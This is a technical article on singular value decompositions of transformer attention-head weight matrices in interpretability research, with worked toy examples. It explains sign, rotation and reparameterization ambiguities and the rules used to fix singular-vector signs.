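# Sign, rotation and factorization ambiguities in singular value decompositions of network weights

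## What does a singular value decomposition of network weights give, and what does it leave open?

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and one strength. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts, apply it to the weight matrices of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They treat the input and output directions, called singular vectors, as possibly meaningful. For example, one might represent grammatical gender and another the vocabulary of newspapers.

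The weights do not fully determine the singular vectors. Flipping the signs of a left singular vector and its matching right singular vector leaves the matrix unchanged, and so does rotating the left and right vectors together when they share the same singular value. Two networks with different weights can also compute the same function, and their decompositions can differ. Whether these ambiguities undermine a claim such as "this direction represents gender" depends on the claim and the network.

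### An attention head and its matrices

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most work on its weights uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the network keeps a vector of $d$ numbers. Every layer reads from this vector by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI language model used in much of the early work, $d$ is 1024.

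The choice of coordinates for the residual stream is arbitrary. If we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same (leaving aside the normalization discussed below). So there is little point in asking what a single coordinate means, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token position to another. With stream vectors written as columns, each head has query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ of size $d_h \times d$, and an output matrix $W_O$ of size $d \times d_h$. The head dimension $d_h$ is 64 in GPT-2 medium.

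The head first decides where to look. It computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the destination token $i$ and a key $W_K x_j$ at each source token $j$, takes their dot product, divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights $A_{ij}$ summing to one. Then it moves something. It computes a value $W_V x_j$ at each source token, adds the values up with the weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the sum by $W_O$ to get the vector that goes into the stream at token $i$. Written out, the four matrices only ever occur in two pairs:

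$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's OV matrix, which maps what the head reads at a source token to what it writes at the destination. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is its QK matrix, which scores how strongly one token attends to another. Both are $d \times d$. Nobody multiplies them out to run a model (Elhage and colleagues call that "horribly inefficient"), but they are convenient to study because their rows and columns both correspond to residual stream dimensions, and the head's internal vectors no longer appear.

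An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has about a million entries, but its rank is at most $d_h = 64$ because everything it passes on goes through the 64 numbers of the value vector. Its outputs therefore span at most 64 of the residual stream's 1024 dimensions, and at least 960 dimensions of the input have no effect on its output. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that an optimizer that changed the OV product freely, without enforcing this limit, would be working on a different family of models. The same bound holds for the QK matrix.

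### The decomposition as a sum of singular components

The SVD of a matrix $M$ of rank $r$ is

$$M = U \Sigma V^T = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T .$$

The right singular vectors $v_k$ have length one and are orthogonal to each other. The same is true of the left singular vectors $u_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive numbers in descending order. Each term $\sigma_k u_k v_k^T$ is a rank-one matrix called a singular component.

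Applying $M$ to a vector $x$ shows what each component does: $Mx = \sum_k \sigma_k (v_k^T x)\, u_k$. The dot product $v_k^T x$ measures how much of $v_k$ the input contains. The component multiplies this amount by $\sigma_k$ and outputs the result along $u_k$. For an OV matrix, $v_k$ is therefore a read direction and $u_k$ is the corresponding write direction.

Take a toy head in a stream of two dimensions, with the OV matrix

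$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The head takes the dot product of its input with $(0.6, 0.8)$ and writes ten times the result along the first output axis. It also takes the dot product with $(0.8, -0.6)$ and writes five times that result along the second. For the input $(2, 1)$, the dot products are 2 and 1, so the output is $(20, 5)$, the same as multiplying by the matrix directly. It is hard to tell from the four matrix entries, 6, 8, 4 and −3, that the head does two separate things.

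The decomposition also ranks the components by size. Among all inputs of length one, $M$ stretches $v_1$ the most, by a factor of $\sigma_1$. Among those at right angles to $v_1$, it stretches $v_2$ the most, and so on. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of $M$ (in the toy head, $100 + 25 = 36 + 64 + 16 + 9$), so by that measure the leading component accounts for 80% of the matrix. Keeping only the $k$ largest components gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $M$, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. A real head in GPT-2 medium therefore has at most 64 components to examine, sorted by size, instead of a million numbers. A large component may still matter little to the model, since it does nothing on text that never activates its read direction.

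Eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only rescales, are the obvious alternative to singular vectors. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect heads that copy tokens, and classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as significantly copying. They also warned that eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some of the tokens it supposedly copies. In an SVD, the input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. Because these two sets of directions are separate, the SVD also suits a head that reads one thing and writes another. However, it relies on lengths and right angles, so its result depends on the units of the residual stream's coordinates.

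For a QK matrix, the left and right singular vectors are both input directions. The score between a destination token $x_i$ and a source token $x_j$ is a sum of products, $\sigma_k (u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j)$, and a component contributes a lot only when $x_i$ has a part along $u_k$ and $x_j$ has a part along $v_k$. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes this as a lock and key, where a matching pair in the QK matrix raises the attention score and the head can then carry information along the singular vectors of its OV matrix.

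Many papers write stream vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product and swaps the roles of the left and right singular vectors. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), for example, which decomposes the heads of the image-and-text model CLIP, a head reads along the *left* singular vector and writes along the *right* one. The mathematics is the same, but a reader who assumes that the right singular vector is always the read direction will confuse reading with writing in these papers.

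### Reading tokens off singular vectors

The practice of giving singular vectors a meaning in words goes back to 2022, when Beren Millidge and Sid Black, working at the AI company Conjecture, described a very simple procedure. Take a weight matrix, for instance the OV matrix of one head, and compute its SVD. Take a singular vector that lives in the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding, the matrix that a language model uses at its very end to turn the stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so this gives about 50,000 scores. Sort them and read the tokens at the top. (The tokens at the bottom form a second list, which turns out to be bound up with the sign of the vector.)

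Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) had already projected weights through the unembedding in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They argued that because every layer adds to the same stream, any vector in it can be treated as though it were the final one and projected onto the vocabulary. This let them interpret the parameters of GPT-2 medium without running the model on any text. They also split each head's matrix into rank-one terms, which they called subheads, but they took the terms directly from the stored weights, pairing column $j$ of $W_O$ with row $j$ of $W_V$ in the column notation used here. The 64 subheads sum to the OV matrix, as do its singular components, but the two sets of vectors generally differ.

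Millidge and Black reported that in the later layers of GPT-2 medium, most of the leading singular vectors gave token lists with a recognizable theme. In one head, the list for one vector contained words about writing, and the lists for others contained words about recordings, or about journals and newspapers. The same procedure gave no themes when applied to random matrices, which rules out the unembedding as the source of the pattern. This control does not establish that the network uses these particular directions one at a time. Millidge and Black also judged what counted as a theme themselves, along with GPT-3, which they found to be a noisy labeller.

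The method was still in use in 2025, when *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* applied it to heads of GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that earlier studies had linked to factual recall. Its formula decomposes $W_O W_V$ as $USV$ and multiplies a row of $V$ by the transposed embedding matrix. If residual stream vectors are columns, as the order of the product suggests, that row is a read direction, and the resulting list shows tokens the head responds to. If code instead stores the weights for row vectors and decomposes $W_V W_O$, a row of $V$ is a write direction, and the list shows tokens the head promotes.

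A theme such as "writing" describes one vector, so it is informative about the network only if the network's weights determine that vector. If another vector would have worked equally well in the decomposition, a different list of tokens would have been an equally valid description of the head.

The later paper *Beyond Components* (2025) assigns functional roles to individual singular directions inside a head, and reports that scaling and swapping some of them controls which gendered pronoun the model predicts. Other methods rely less on single vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds representative tokens for a head by projecting the unembedding onto the head's entire subspace, which avoids choosing a basis. It credits the token-reading idea to Millidge and Black. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*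 (2026) addresses the separate question of whether singular vectors line up with the features a network represents.

### Same matrix, or same function

Four ambiguities affect the identity of a singular vector. Replacing $u_k$ and $v_k$ by $-u_k$ and $-v_k$ leaves their component unchanged, so the sign of each pair is arbitrary. When several singular values are equal, one can rotate their read directions among themselves, apply the same rotation to their write directions, and still have a valid SVD. Infinitely many pairs of value and output matrices multiply to the same OV matrix. Finally, a transformer normalizes the stream before each read and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain, so the matrix to decompose depends on whether one counts that gain as part of the stream or the weights.

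A singular value decomposition leaves sign and rotation free. Different choices change how the matrix $M$ is described but leave all its entries the same, so no choice of sign is more correct than another, even when $M$ is known exactly.

The split into factors and the gain are freedoms of the parameters, meaning that the matrices themselves can change without changing the network's function. Such a change is called a reparameterization, or in some papers a gauge transformation. The simplest case is a rescaling that multiplies a head's value weights by a positive number $c$ and divides its output weights by $c$. The head's output is the same for every input, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the gradients with respect to the weights change. More generally, any invertible matrix applied to the values can be undone by its inverse on the output side. *Scaling Linear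 Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this fact when merging models, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists it among the standard symmetries of attention.

These two parameter freedoms do different amounts of damage. Changing the split leaves $W_O W_V$ alone, so it cannot affect anything computed from the OV matrix. It can affect an SVD of $W_V$ by itself, and it can replace the subheads of Dar and colleagues with quite different ones. Moving the gain is worse, because it changes the OV matrix too. In the toy head, suppose that the first coordinate of the input arrives at half its former size and that the first column of $M$ doubles to compensate. The outputs are what they always were. But the matrix is now

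$$M' = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 8 \\ 8 & -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

its singular values are about 15.5 and 6.5 where they used to be 10 and 5, and its leading read direction has swung from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to about $(0.92, 0.40)$.

Neither matrix has tied singular values, so each has exactly one SVD apart from signs, and the two SVDs differ. Adding a little noise to $M$ and decomposing it again can expose an unstable sign or rotation, because the singular vectors change even though the matrix has barely changed. Both $M$ and $M'$ would pass this test, so finding a parameter freedom requires writing down a second set of weights with the same function and decomposing those as well.

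## Why is the sign of a singular vector arbitrary, and can it be fixed?

The leading component of the toy head reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and writes along $(1, 0)$. A program that decomposes the same matrix could just as well return $(-0.6, -0.8)$ and $(-1, 0)$, because the two minus signs cancel in the product:

$$10 \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} .$$

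Flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a component leaves it unchanged, because $\sigma_k(-u_k)(-v_k)^T = \sigma_k u_k v_k^T$. Flipping only one of them changes the matrix. If we change $u_1$ to $(-1, 0)$ and leave $v_1$ alone, the first row of the matrix becomes $(-6, -8)$, which belongs to a different head. A singular value of −10 would restore the original matrix, but singular values are positive by definition.

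If the singular values are all different, the decomposition can vary only by these joint flips. Each read direction satisfies $M^T M v_k = \sigma_k^2 v_k$. When no other component has the same $\sigma_k$, the solutions form a line through the origin, which contains exactly two unit vectors, $v_k$ and $-v_k$. Once we pick one, the write direction follows from $u_k = M v_k / \sigma_k$. Each component therefore has two possible signs, independent of the others, so the toy head has four valid decompositions and a head of rank 64 has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so decomposing all of them involves 24,576 arbitrary signs.

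A program still has to return one sign or the other. According to PyTorch's documentation for `torch.linalg.svd`, which many interpretability researchers use, different hardware and software may compute different singular vectors for the same matrix. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, describe the sign as a by-product of steps that keep the calculation numerically stable. They decomposed a small matrix with MATLAB's two standard routines, `svd` and `svds`, and got opposite signs for the first three pairs of vectors. The `svds` routine also has a random component, so its results can differ between runs on the same matrix.

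### Two ends, two lists of tokens

The sign matters when someone interprets a vector by its token scores. Flipping the vector negates all 50,000 scores, which reverses the ranking. A researcher who looks only at the top of the list will therefore describe the vector by a different theme depending on which sign the routine returned.

Millidge and Black compared the tokens at both ends of singular vectors in GPT-2 medium. The two ends usually belonged to the same broad concept but covered different aspects of it. For example, one vector had words about hearing at one end and words about listening at the other. For the first singular vector of a head, the two ends were almost always the most frequent and the least frequent tokens in the vocabulary. Occasionally, the two ends had opposite meanings. The best-known case is head 3 of layer 22, where one direction had fire at one end and ice at the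 other.

Millidge and Black argued that opposites such as fire and ice can share a direction with little interference because they are naturally anticorrelated. By the same reasoning, two closely related themes should be poorly suited to opposite ends of a direction, since both will often be relevant to the same text. Millidge and Black recognized this difficulty, but they usually found related themes at the two ends. They also guessed that opposed pairs in the weights might reflect opposed pairs in the residual stream itself, but did not test this.

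They held that each singular vector has two real sides, but that it is arbitrary which one is called "positive" and which "negative". If the routine returns the vector with the opposite sign, the same two lists come out with their labels swapped. When they deleted one component from a head and decomposed the edited matrix again, some of the remaining vectors could come back with their signs flipped, so they had to print both lists for every vector to show that nothing else had changed.

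Deleting a component requires no choice of sign, since it subtracts $\sigma_k u_k v_k^T$. It also removes both ends of the component, so it can't remove "fire" from one end and keep "ice" at the other. When Millidge and Black deleted the component they had labelled fire, the model gave the word "fire" a lower probability after a prompt that strongly favoured it. Deleting another component of the same head, labelled ice, raised that probability. These effects would be the same under any of the $2^{64}$ sign patterns, though they come from a single example.

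One commenter on their post suspected, from experience on past projects, that the positive/negative distinction "might be a red herring", and suggested trying non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative entries. The comment gave no further evidence, but the suspicion has some merit. Any sorted list has a bottom, so the existence of a second list is not evidence about the network. A recognizable theme at the bottom is better evidence, because random matrices did not produce themes, but it is evidence only about the weights and the vocabulary. If the inputs that a head receives on real text always have a positive dot product with $v_k$, the head writes only along $+u_k$, and the list for $-u_k$ describes an output that the head could produce but never does.

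Another commenter put a similar worry in terms of rays and directions. A network might store a feature as a ray, a half-line starting at the origin, but the SVD can only find the whole line. Whether a component works as one ray or two depends on the activations, which one can test by running the model on text and checking whether $v_k^T x$ takes both signs.

Later methods handle the two opposite directions of a singular vector differently. *From Weights to Concepts* describes a singular vector of CLIP as a sum of a few text concepts with non-negative coefficients. For example, it describes one vector in a late layer as 0.31 times "pink red", plus 0.16 times "red telephone", plus smaller amounts of other reds. If the SVD routine had returned the opposite vector, these concepts would have needed negative coefficients, so the algorithm would have had to use other concepts. Each description therefore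 covers only one of the two directions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* reports that words carrying more information have larger projections onto the read directions of OV matrices. With signed projections, that claim would depend on which sign the routine returned, so the paper uses absolute values. It interprets the positive and negative directions as two separate features.

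### What a joint flip leaves alone

Flipping both singular vectors together swaps the ends of the read and write directions, so each read end stays paired with the same write end. The head still writes along $+u_k$ for inputs on the $+v_k$ side and along $-u_k$ for inputs on the $-v_k$ side. For the earlier input $(2, 1)$, the toy head's first component writes $(20, 0)$. With both vectors flipped, the dot product with the read direction is −2 instead of 2, and the output is $10 \times (-2) \times (-1, 0)$, which is again $(20, 0)$. A description of a component should therefore put the top list of $v_k$ next to the top list of $u_k$, and the bottom list next to the bottom list. Someone who orients each vector separately, by whichever list looks more meaningful, can mismatch the ends and wrongly claim that a head that maps fire to fire maps it to ice.

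The pairing works the same way in a QK matrix. Each component adds $\sigma_k (u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j)$ to the score, which is positive when the destination and source tokens are both on the plus side or both on the minus side. Flipping $u_k$ and $v_k$ together changes the sign of both factors, so the score stays the same.

The dot product $u_k \cdot v_k$ also stays the same when both vectors flip sign, since $(-u_k) \cdot (-v_k) = u_k \cdot v_k$. In an OV matrix, if the source token contains one unit of $v_k$, the component writes $\sigma_k u_k$ at the destination, and the part of that output along $v_k$ has size $\sigma_k (u_k \cdot v_k)$. The head therefore adds more of the direction it read when the dot product is positive, and writes against that direction when it is negative, cancelling some of whatever the destination already had of it.

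The toy head happens to contain both cases:

- In the first component, $u_1 \cdot v_1 = (1, 0) \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6$. Feeding in $v_1$ gives the output $(10, 0)$, whose part along $v_1$ is $+6$. This component reinforces what it read.
- In the second, $u_2 \cdot v_2 = (0, 1) \cdot (0.8, -0.6) = -0.6$. Feeding in $v_2$ gives $(0, 5)$, whose part along $v_2$ is $-3$. This component cancels what it read.

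Flipping the signs of both vectors in either pair leaves the values of $u_k \cdot v_k$ at 0.6 and −0.6, while flipping only one vector changes the sign of that pair's dot product because it changes the matrix. The two contributions, 6 and −3, add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. This connects $u_k \cdot v_k$ to the eigenvalue test for copying heads.

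The size of the dot product matters as much as its sign. In a stream of 1024 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in absolute value by chance. A component with $u_k \cdot v_k = -0.02$ mostly writes something unrelated to what it read, so it would be a mistake to call it a cancelling component.

The Python library scikit-learn relies on this invariance in a routine that finds the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix from its SVD. Comments in the source code, in Debian's *extmath.py*, explain the reasoning. Each singular value of a symmetric matrix is the absolute value of an eigenvalue, so the singular values don't include the eigenvalue's sign. The routine recovers it from the sign of $u_k \cdot v_k$. It doesn't standardize the signs of the vectors first, because the dot product is the same either way.

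### Two rules for choosing a sign

For many purposes it is enough that everyone gets the same sign, and a simple rule will do. The function `svd_flip` in scikit-learn works on one pair of vectors at a time:

1. Find the entry of $u_k$ with the largest absolute value.
2. Take the sign of that entry, $+1$ or $-1$.
3. Multiply both $u_k$ and $v_k$ by it.

The entry of $u_k$ that is largest in absolute value is now positive, and the component has not changed because both vectors were multiplied by the same factor. If the routine returned $(0, -1)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ for the toy head's second component, the largest entry of $u_2$ in absolute value is −1, so the function flips both vectors and gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) gives a simpler rule that uses the first non-zero entry instead.

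The function can also base the decision on $v_k$, which may give a different answer. Suppose the second row of the toy head were $(-4, 3)$ instead of $(4, -3)$. The second component could then be $u_2 = (0, 1)$ with $v_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, or the negatives of both. We keep this pair if we go by $u_2$, but flip it if we go by $v_2$, whose largest entry in absolute value is −0.8. According to the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.5* (2024), its principal component analysis used to set signs from the transformed data and now sets them from the component vectors, so that its different solvers agree. The same analysis can therefore give opposite but equally valid signs before and after the update.

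Bro and colleagues objected to the largest-entry rule because it makes the sign reproducible but not meaningful. They wanted a singular vector to point the same way as most of the data it summarizes. In their example, a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries, every number is positive, but MATLAB returned a first right singular vector with only negative entries.

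Their algorithm, published in the *Journal of Chemometrics* in 2008, lets the columns of the matrix vote on the sign of $u_k$ and the rows vote on the sign of $v_k$. First subtract all the other components, which leaves a matrix $Y$. (They note that ordinary SVDs do not need this step, although related methods with correlated components do.) Then compute two sums, where $y_j$ runs over the columns of $Y$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ over its rows, written as column vectors:

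$$s_k^{\text{left}} = \sum_j \operatorname{sign}(u_k^T y_j)\,(u_k^T y_j)^2, \qquad s_k^{\text{right}} = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(v_k^T \tilde{y}_i)\,(v_k^T \tilde{y}_i)^2 .$$

Each column that points the same way as $u_k$ adds to the left sum, and each column that points the other way subtracts from it. Columns that lie further along the direction have more weight. If both sums are positive, the method keeps the pair, and if both are negative, it flips the pair. If the sums have opposite signs, the method uses the sign of the one with the larger absolute value to keep or flip both vectors together, because flipping only one would change the matrix.

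The modified toy head gives such a disagreement. We start from $u_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. After subtracting the first component, the columns are $(0, -4)$ and $(0, 3)$. Their dot products with $u_2$ are $-4$ and $3$, so the left sum is $-16 + 9 = -7$. The rows are $(0, 0)$ and $(-4, 3)$, and their dot products with $v_2$ are $0$ and $5$, so the right sum is $25$. The right sum has the larger magnitude and is positive, so the pair keeps its signs.

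Bro and colleagues tested the algorithm on 265 photographs of ten people. They drew 200 of the photographs at random, decomposed them, and repeated this with another draw. Without a sign rule, the second singular vector, displayed as a face, came out as a photographic negative on some runs, and the third occasionally did too. With the rule, each face had the same sign in every run. The rule also stabilized the signs in 100 random resamplings of a set of 61 fluorescence spectra.

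### When the data are weights

If we run the algorithm on an OV matrix, the columns take the place of data such as photographs or spectra. Column $j$ is what the head writes when its input is one unit of residual stream coordinate $j$. The rows are the corresponding input patterns, one for each output coordinate. The algorithm therefore bases the sign on a column and a row for each stream coordinate, and the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

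The formula makes this plainer still. Since $u_k^T M = \sigma_k v_k^T$, the dot product of $u_k$ with column $j$ is just $\sigma_k$ times entry $j$ of $v_k$. The left sum is then

$$s_k^{\text{left}} = \sigma_k^2 \left( \sum_{j:\, v_{kj} > 0} v_{kj}^2 \; - \sum_{j:\, v_{kj} < 0} v_{kj}^2 \right),$$

and the right sum is the same expression with the entries of $u_k$. (In the example, $25 \times (0.36 - 0.64) = -7$.) So the algorithm compares the total weight of the positive entries with that of the negative ones. For a fluorescence spectrum, where a positive number means light, this is a sensible thing to ask. For a direction in the residual stream, it is hard to see why it would be. Rotating the stream would give the coordinates different entries and could reverse the vote. The largest-entry rule has the same weakness.

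It would make more sense to choose the sign from activations. One can run the model on a body of text, collect the head's input vectors $x$, and choose the sign that makes $\sum_x \operatorname{sign}(v_k^T x)(v_k^T x)^2$ positive. The positive side is then the one that this text activates more strongly. This choice does not depend on the stream's coordinates, but it does depend on the text, and it is unclear for a component that uses both sides about equally.

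### Near a tie

Both rules become unreliable when the quantities they compare are nearly equal. For example, the largest-entry rule leaves a write direction of about $(0.71, -0.70, 0.08)$ unchanged because its largest entry is positive. Retraining or rounding could change the vector slightly, to $(0.70, -0.71, 0.08)$. The largest entry is then negative, so the rule returns $(-0.70, 0.71, -0.08)$, which points in nearly the opposite direction from the first result. If the two entries were exactly equal in size, the rule could choose between them only by their order. *Laplacian Canonization* (2023) shows more generally that a rule that ignores the order of the entries can fix a vector's sign only if no reordering turns the vector into its negative.

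The voting algorithm can fail in two ways. The first, which Bro and colleagues acknowledge, occurs when the dot products are close to zero. The sign is then arbitrary because the data point equally in both directions. Using both votes helps only if one of them is decisive. Near-zero dot products are probably more common with weights than with spectra. If the 1024 entries of a vector behave like random draws around zero, their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and a typical vote is only about 5% of the largest possible one.

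In the second case, both sums can be large but equal in size and opposite in sign. This happens for every component whose output direction is exactly opposite to its input direction, $u_k = -v_k$. The left sum depends on the entries of $v_k$ and the right sum on the entries of $u_k$, which are the same numbers with opposite signs. For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $u = (-0.6, -0.8)$ and $\sigma = 10$, the left sum is $+100$ and the right sum is $-100$, so rounding errors can determine which sign is chosen. A component whose two directions are only roughly opposite can come close to the same tie.

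### Why no rule can be continuous everywhere

A cleverer rule can move these ties elsewhere, but no rule can get rid of them. To see this, take a read direction $v(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and turn it steadily through half a circle, from $\theta = 0°$ to $\theta = 180°$, where it reaches $-v(0°)$. Let the write direction turn with it, so that $u = v$ throughout, and add a second component at right angles:

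$$M(\theta) = 10\, v(\theta)\, v(\theta)^T + 5\, w(\theta)\, w(\theta)^T, \qquad w(\theta) = (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta).$$

The matrix starts with 10 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After a 90° rotation, the diagonal is 5 and 10. After 180°, the result is the original matrix, because $v$ and $-v$ give the same component.

Suppose a rule assigns a sign to the leading pair at every angle, using only the matrix, and the result never jumps. At 0° the rule gives either $v(0°)$ or $-v(0°)$. Say it gives $v(0°)$. As the angle grows, it must keep giving $v(\theta)$, because switching to $-v(\theta)$ would be a jump to the opposite side of the circle. So at 180° it gives $v(180°)$, which is $-v(0°)$. But the matrix at 180° is the same as at 0°, so a rule that uses only the matrix must give $v(0°)$ again. This is a contradiction, so any such rule must jump at some angle.

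Under the largest-entry rule and the voting algorithm, the singular vector jumps at 135°, where $v$ is $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and its two entries are equal in magnitude. Under the first-entry rule, it jumps at 90°, where the first entry passes through zero. A vote by activations from a fixed body of text must also produce a jump somewhere. The singular values stay at 10 and 5 throughout the turn, so the jumps are not caused by singular values coming close together. The PyTorch documentation warns more generally that the vectors its routine returns are not continuous functions of the matrix.

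Someone who follows a head through training can avoid jumps by dropping the fixed rule and instead flipping the new pair at each checkpoint if its $v_k$ has a negative dot product with the previous checkpoint's $v_k$. This works as long as the direction moves only a little between checkpoints. However, the sign then depends on the path the weights took as well as on the weights themselves, so after a half turn like the one above, the method would assign opposite signs to $v_k$ for two identical matrices.

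## When can singular vectors be rotated without changing the matrix?

Suppose the second component of the toy head were as strong as the first, so that both singular values were 10. The OV matrix would then have at least two decompositions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 8 & -6 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 10 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

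$$\phantom{\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 8 & -6 \end{pmatrix}} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 10 \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

In the first decomposition, the leading component reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and writes along the first axis. In the second, it reads along the first axis and writes along $(0.6, 0.8)$. No combination of sign flips turns one into the other. A head with unequal singular values maps the circle of unit-length inputs to an ellipse whose axes are the write directions. This head maps the circle to another circle, which has no distinguished axes.

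### Equal singular values

Suppose $m$ components share the singular value $\sigma$. Put their write directions into the columns of a matrix $U_g$ and their read directions into the columns of $V_g$. Together they contribute $\sigma U_g V_g^T$ to the OV matrix. Now take any orthogonal $m \times m$ matrix $R$, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so that $R R^T = I$. Applying it to both sets of vectors gives

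$$\sigma (U_g R)(V_g R)^T = \sigma U_g R R^T V_g^T = \sigma U_g V_g^T .$$

The new columns are still orthonormal, because $(U_g R)^T (U_g R) = R^T R = I$, so the result is another valid SVD. The same $R$ has to act on both sides, since rotating only the write directions would give $\sigma U_g R V_g^T$, a different matrix. For a single component, $R$ can only be $1$ or $-1$, and $R = -1$ is the joint sign flip.

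There is no other freedom among the components with nonzero singular values, as *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) proves. A short version of the argument starts from two decompositions of the same $M$, with read directions $V$ and $\tilde V$. Both sets span the same subspace, so $\tilde V = V T$ for some orthogonal $T$. The columns of both are eigenvectors of $M^T M$ with the eigenvalues $\sigma_k^2$ in the same order, so $\Sigma^2 T = T \Sigma^2$. For each entry of $T$ this reads

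$$(\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2)\, T_{ij} = 0 .$$

An entry $T_{ij}$ can therefore be nonzero only if $\sigma_i = \sigma_j$, so $T$ mixes only components with equal singular values. Since $u_k = M v_k / \sigma_k$, the same $T$ transforms the write directions, giving $\tilde U = U T$.

Every choice of $R$ preserves the subspace the group reads from, the subspace it writes to, and the pairing between them. The matrix maps an input $V_g a$ in the read subspace to $\sigma U_g a$, so each read direction has a definite partner in the write subspace, although no set of directions within either subspace is special.

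This is a weaker guarantee than the one for signs. Deleting a component gave the same edited matrix under every choice of sign, but here deleting the leading component leaves the second row $(8, -6)$ under the first decomposition and the second column $(8, -6)$ under the other. The dot product $u_k \cdot v_k$, which separates components that reinforce what they read from those that cancel it, isn't safe either. If we rotate the first decomposition by an angle $\varphi$, the leading component has

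$$u_1 \cdot v_1 = 0.6 \cos 2\varphi + 0.8 \sin 2\varphi ,$$

which takes every value from −1 to 1. At about 27° the head has one component that exactly copies its direction and another that exactly reverses it. At about 72° it has two components that each write at right angles to what they read. The sum of the dot products over the group is zero in both cases, and in general that sum does not depend on $R$. Deleting the whole group doesn't depend on it either.

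### Singular value zero

The left and right singular vectors with singular value zero can be rotated independently, each set by its own orthogonal matrix, because their contribution to the matrix is $0 \cdot U_0 V_0^T = 0$ whatever the vectors are.

This case occurs in every head of GPT-2 medium. Each head's OV matrix has rank at most 64, so at least 960 of the 1024 singular vectors on each side of a full decomposition have singular value zero. The right-hand ones span the inputs that the head maps to zero, and the left-hand ones span the outputs that it cannot produce. The OV matrix determines both subspaces but not the individual vectors that span them, and choosing an orthonormal basis for a 960-dimensional subspace involves 460,320 free angles on each side.

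In practice, rounding errors replace the zeros with tiny positive numbers, which the routine sorts with the rest, so component 65 looks like the natural successor to component 64. A list of tokens for component 65 would reflect rounding errors and the routine's internal choices, and pairing its left and right vectors would be meaningless. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only the first $d_h$ components, or fewer if the rank is lower.

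### How unlikely exact ties are

Architecture forces the zeros, but nothing in it forces two nonzero singular values to be equal. Keller (2007), in *Multiple eigenvalues*, counted how many independent conditions the entries of a matrix must satisfy for a tie. Among matrices of rank $r$ with $J$ distinct nonzero singular values of multiplicities $k_1, \dots, k_J$, the number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{J} k_j (k_j - 1) + r - J .$$

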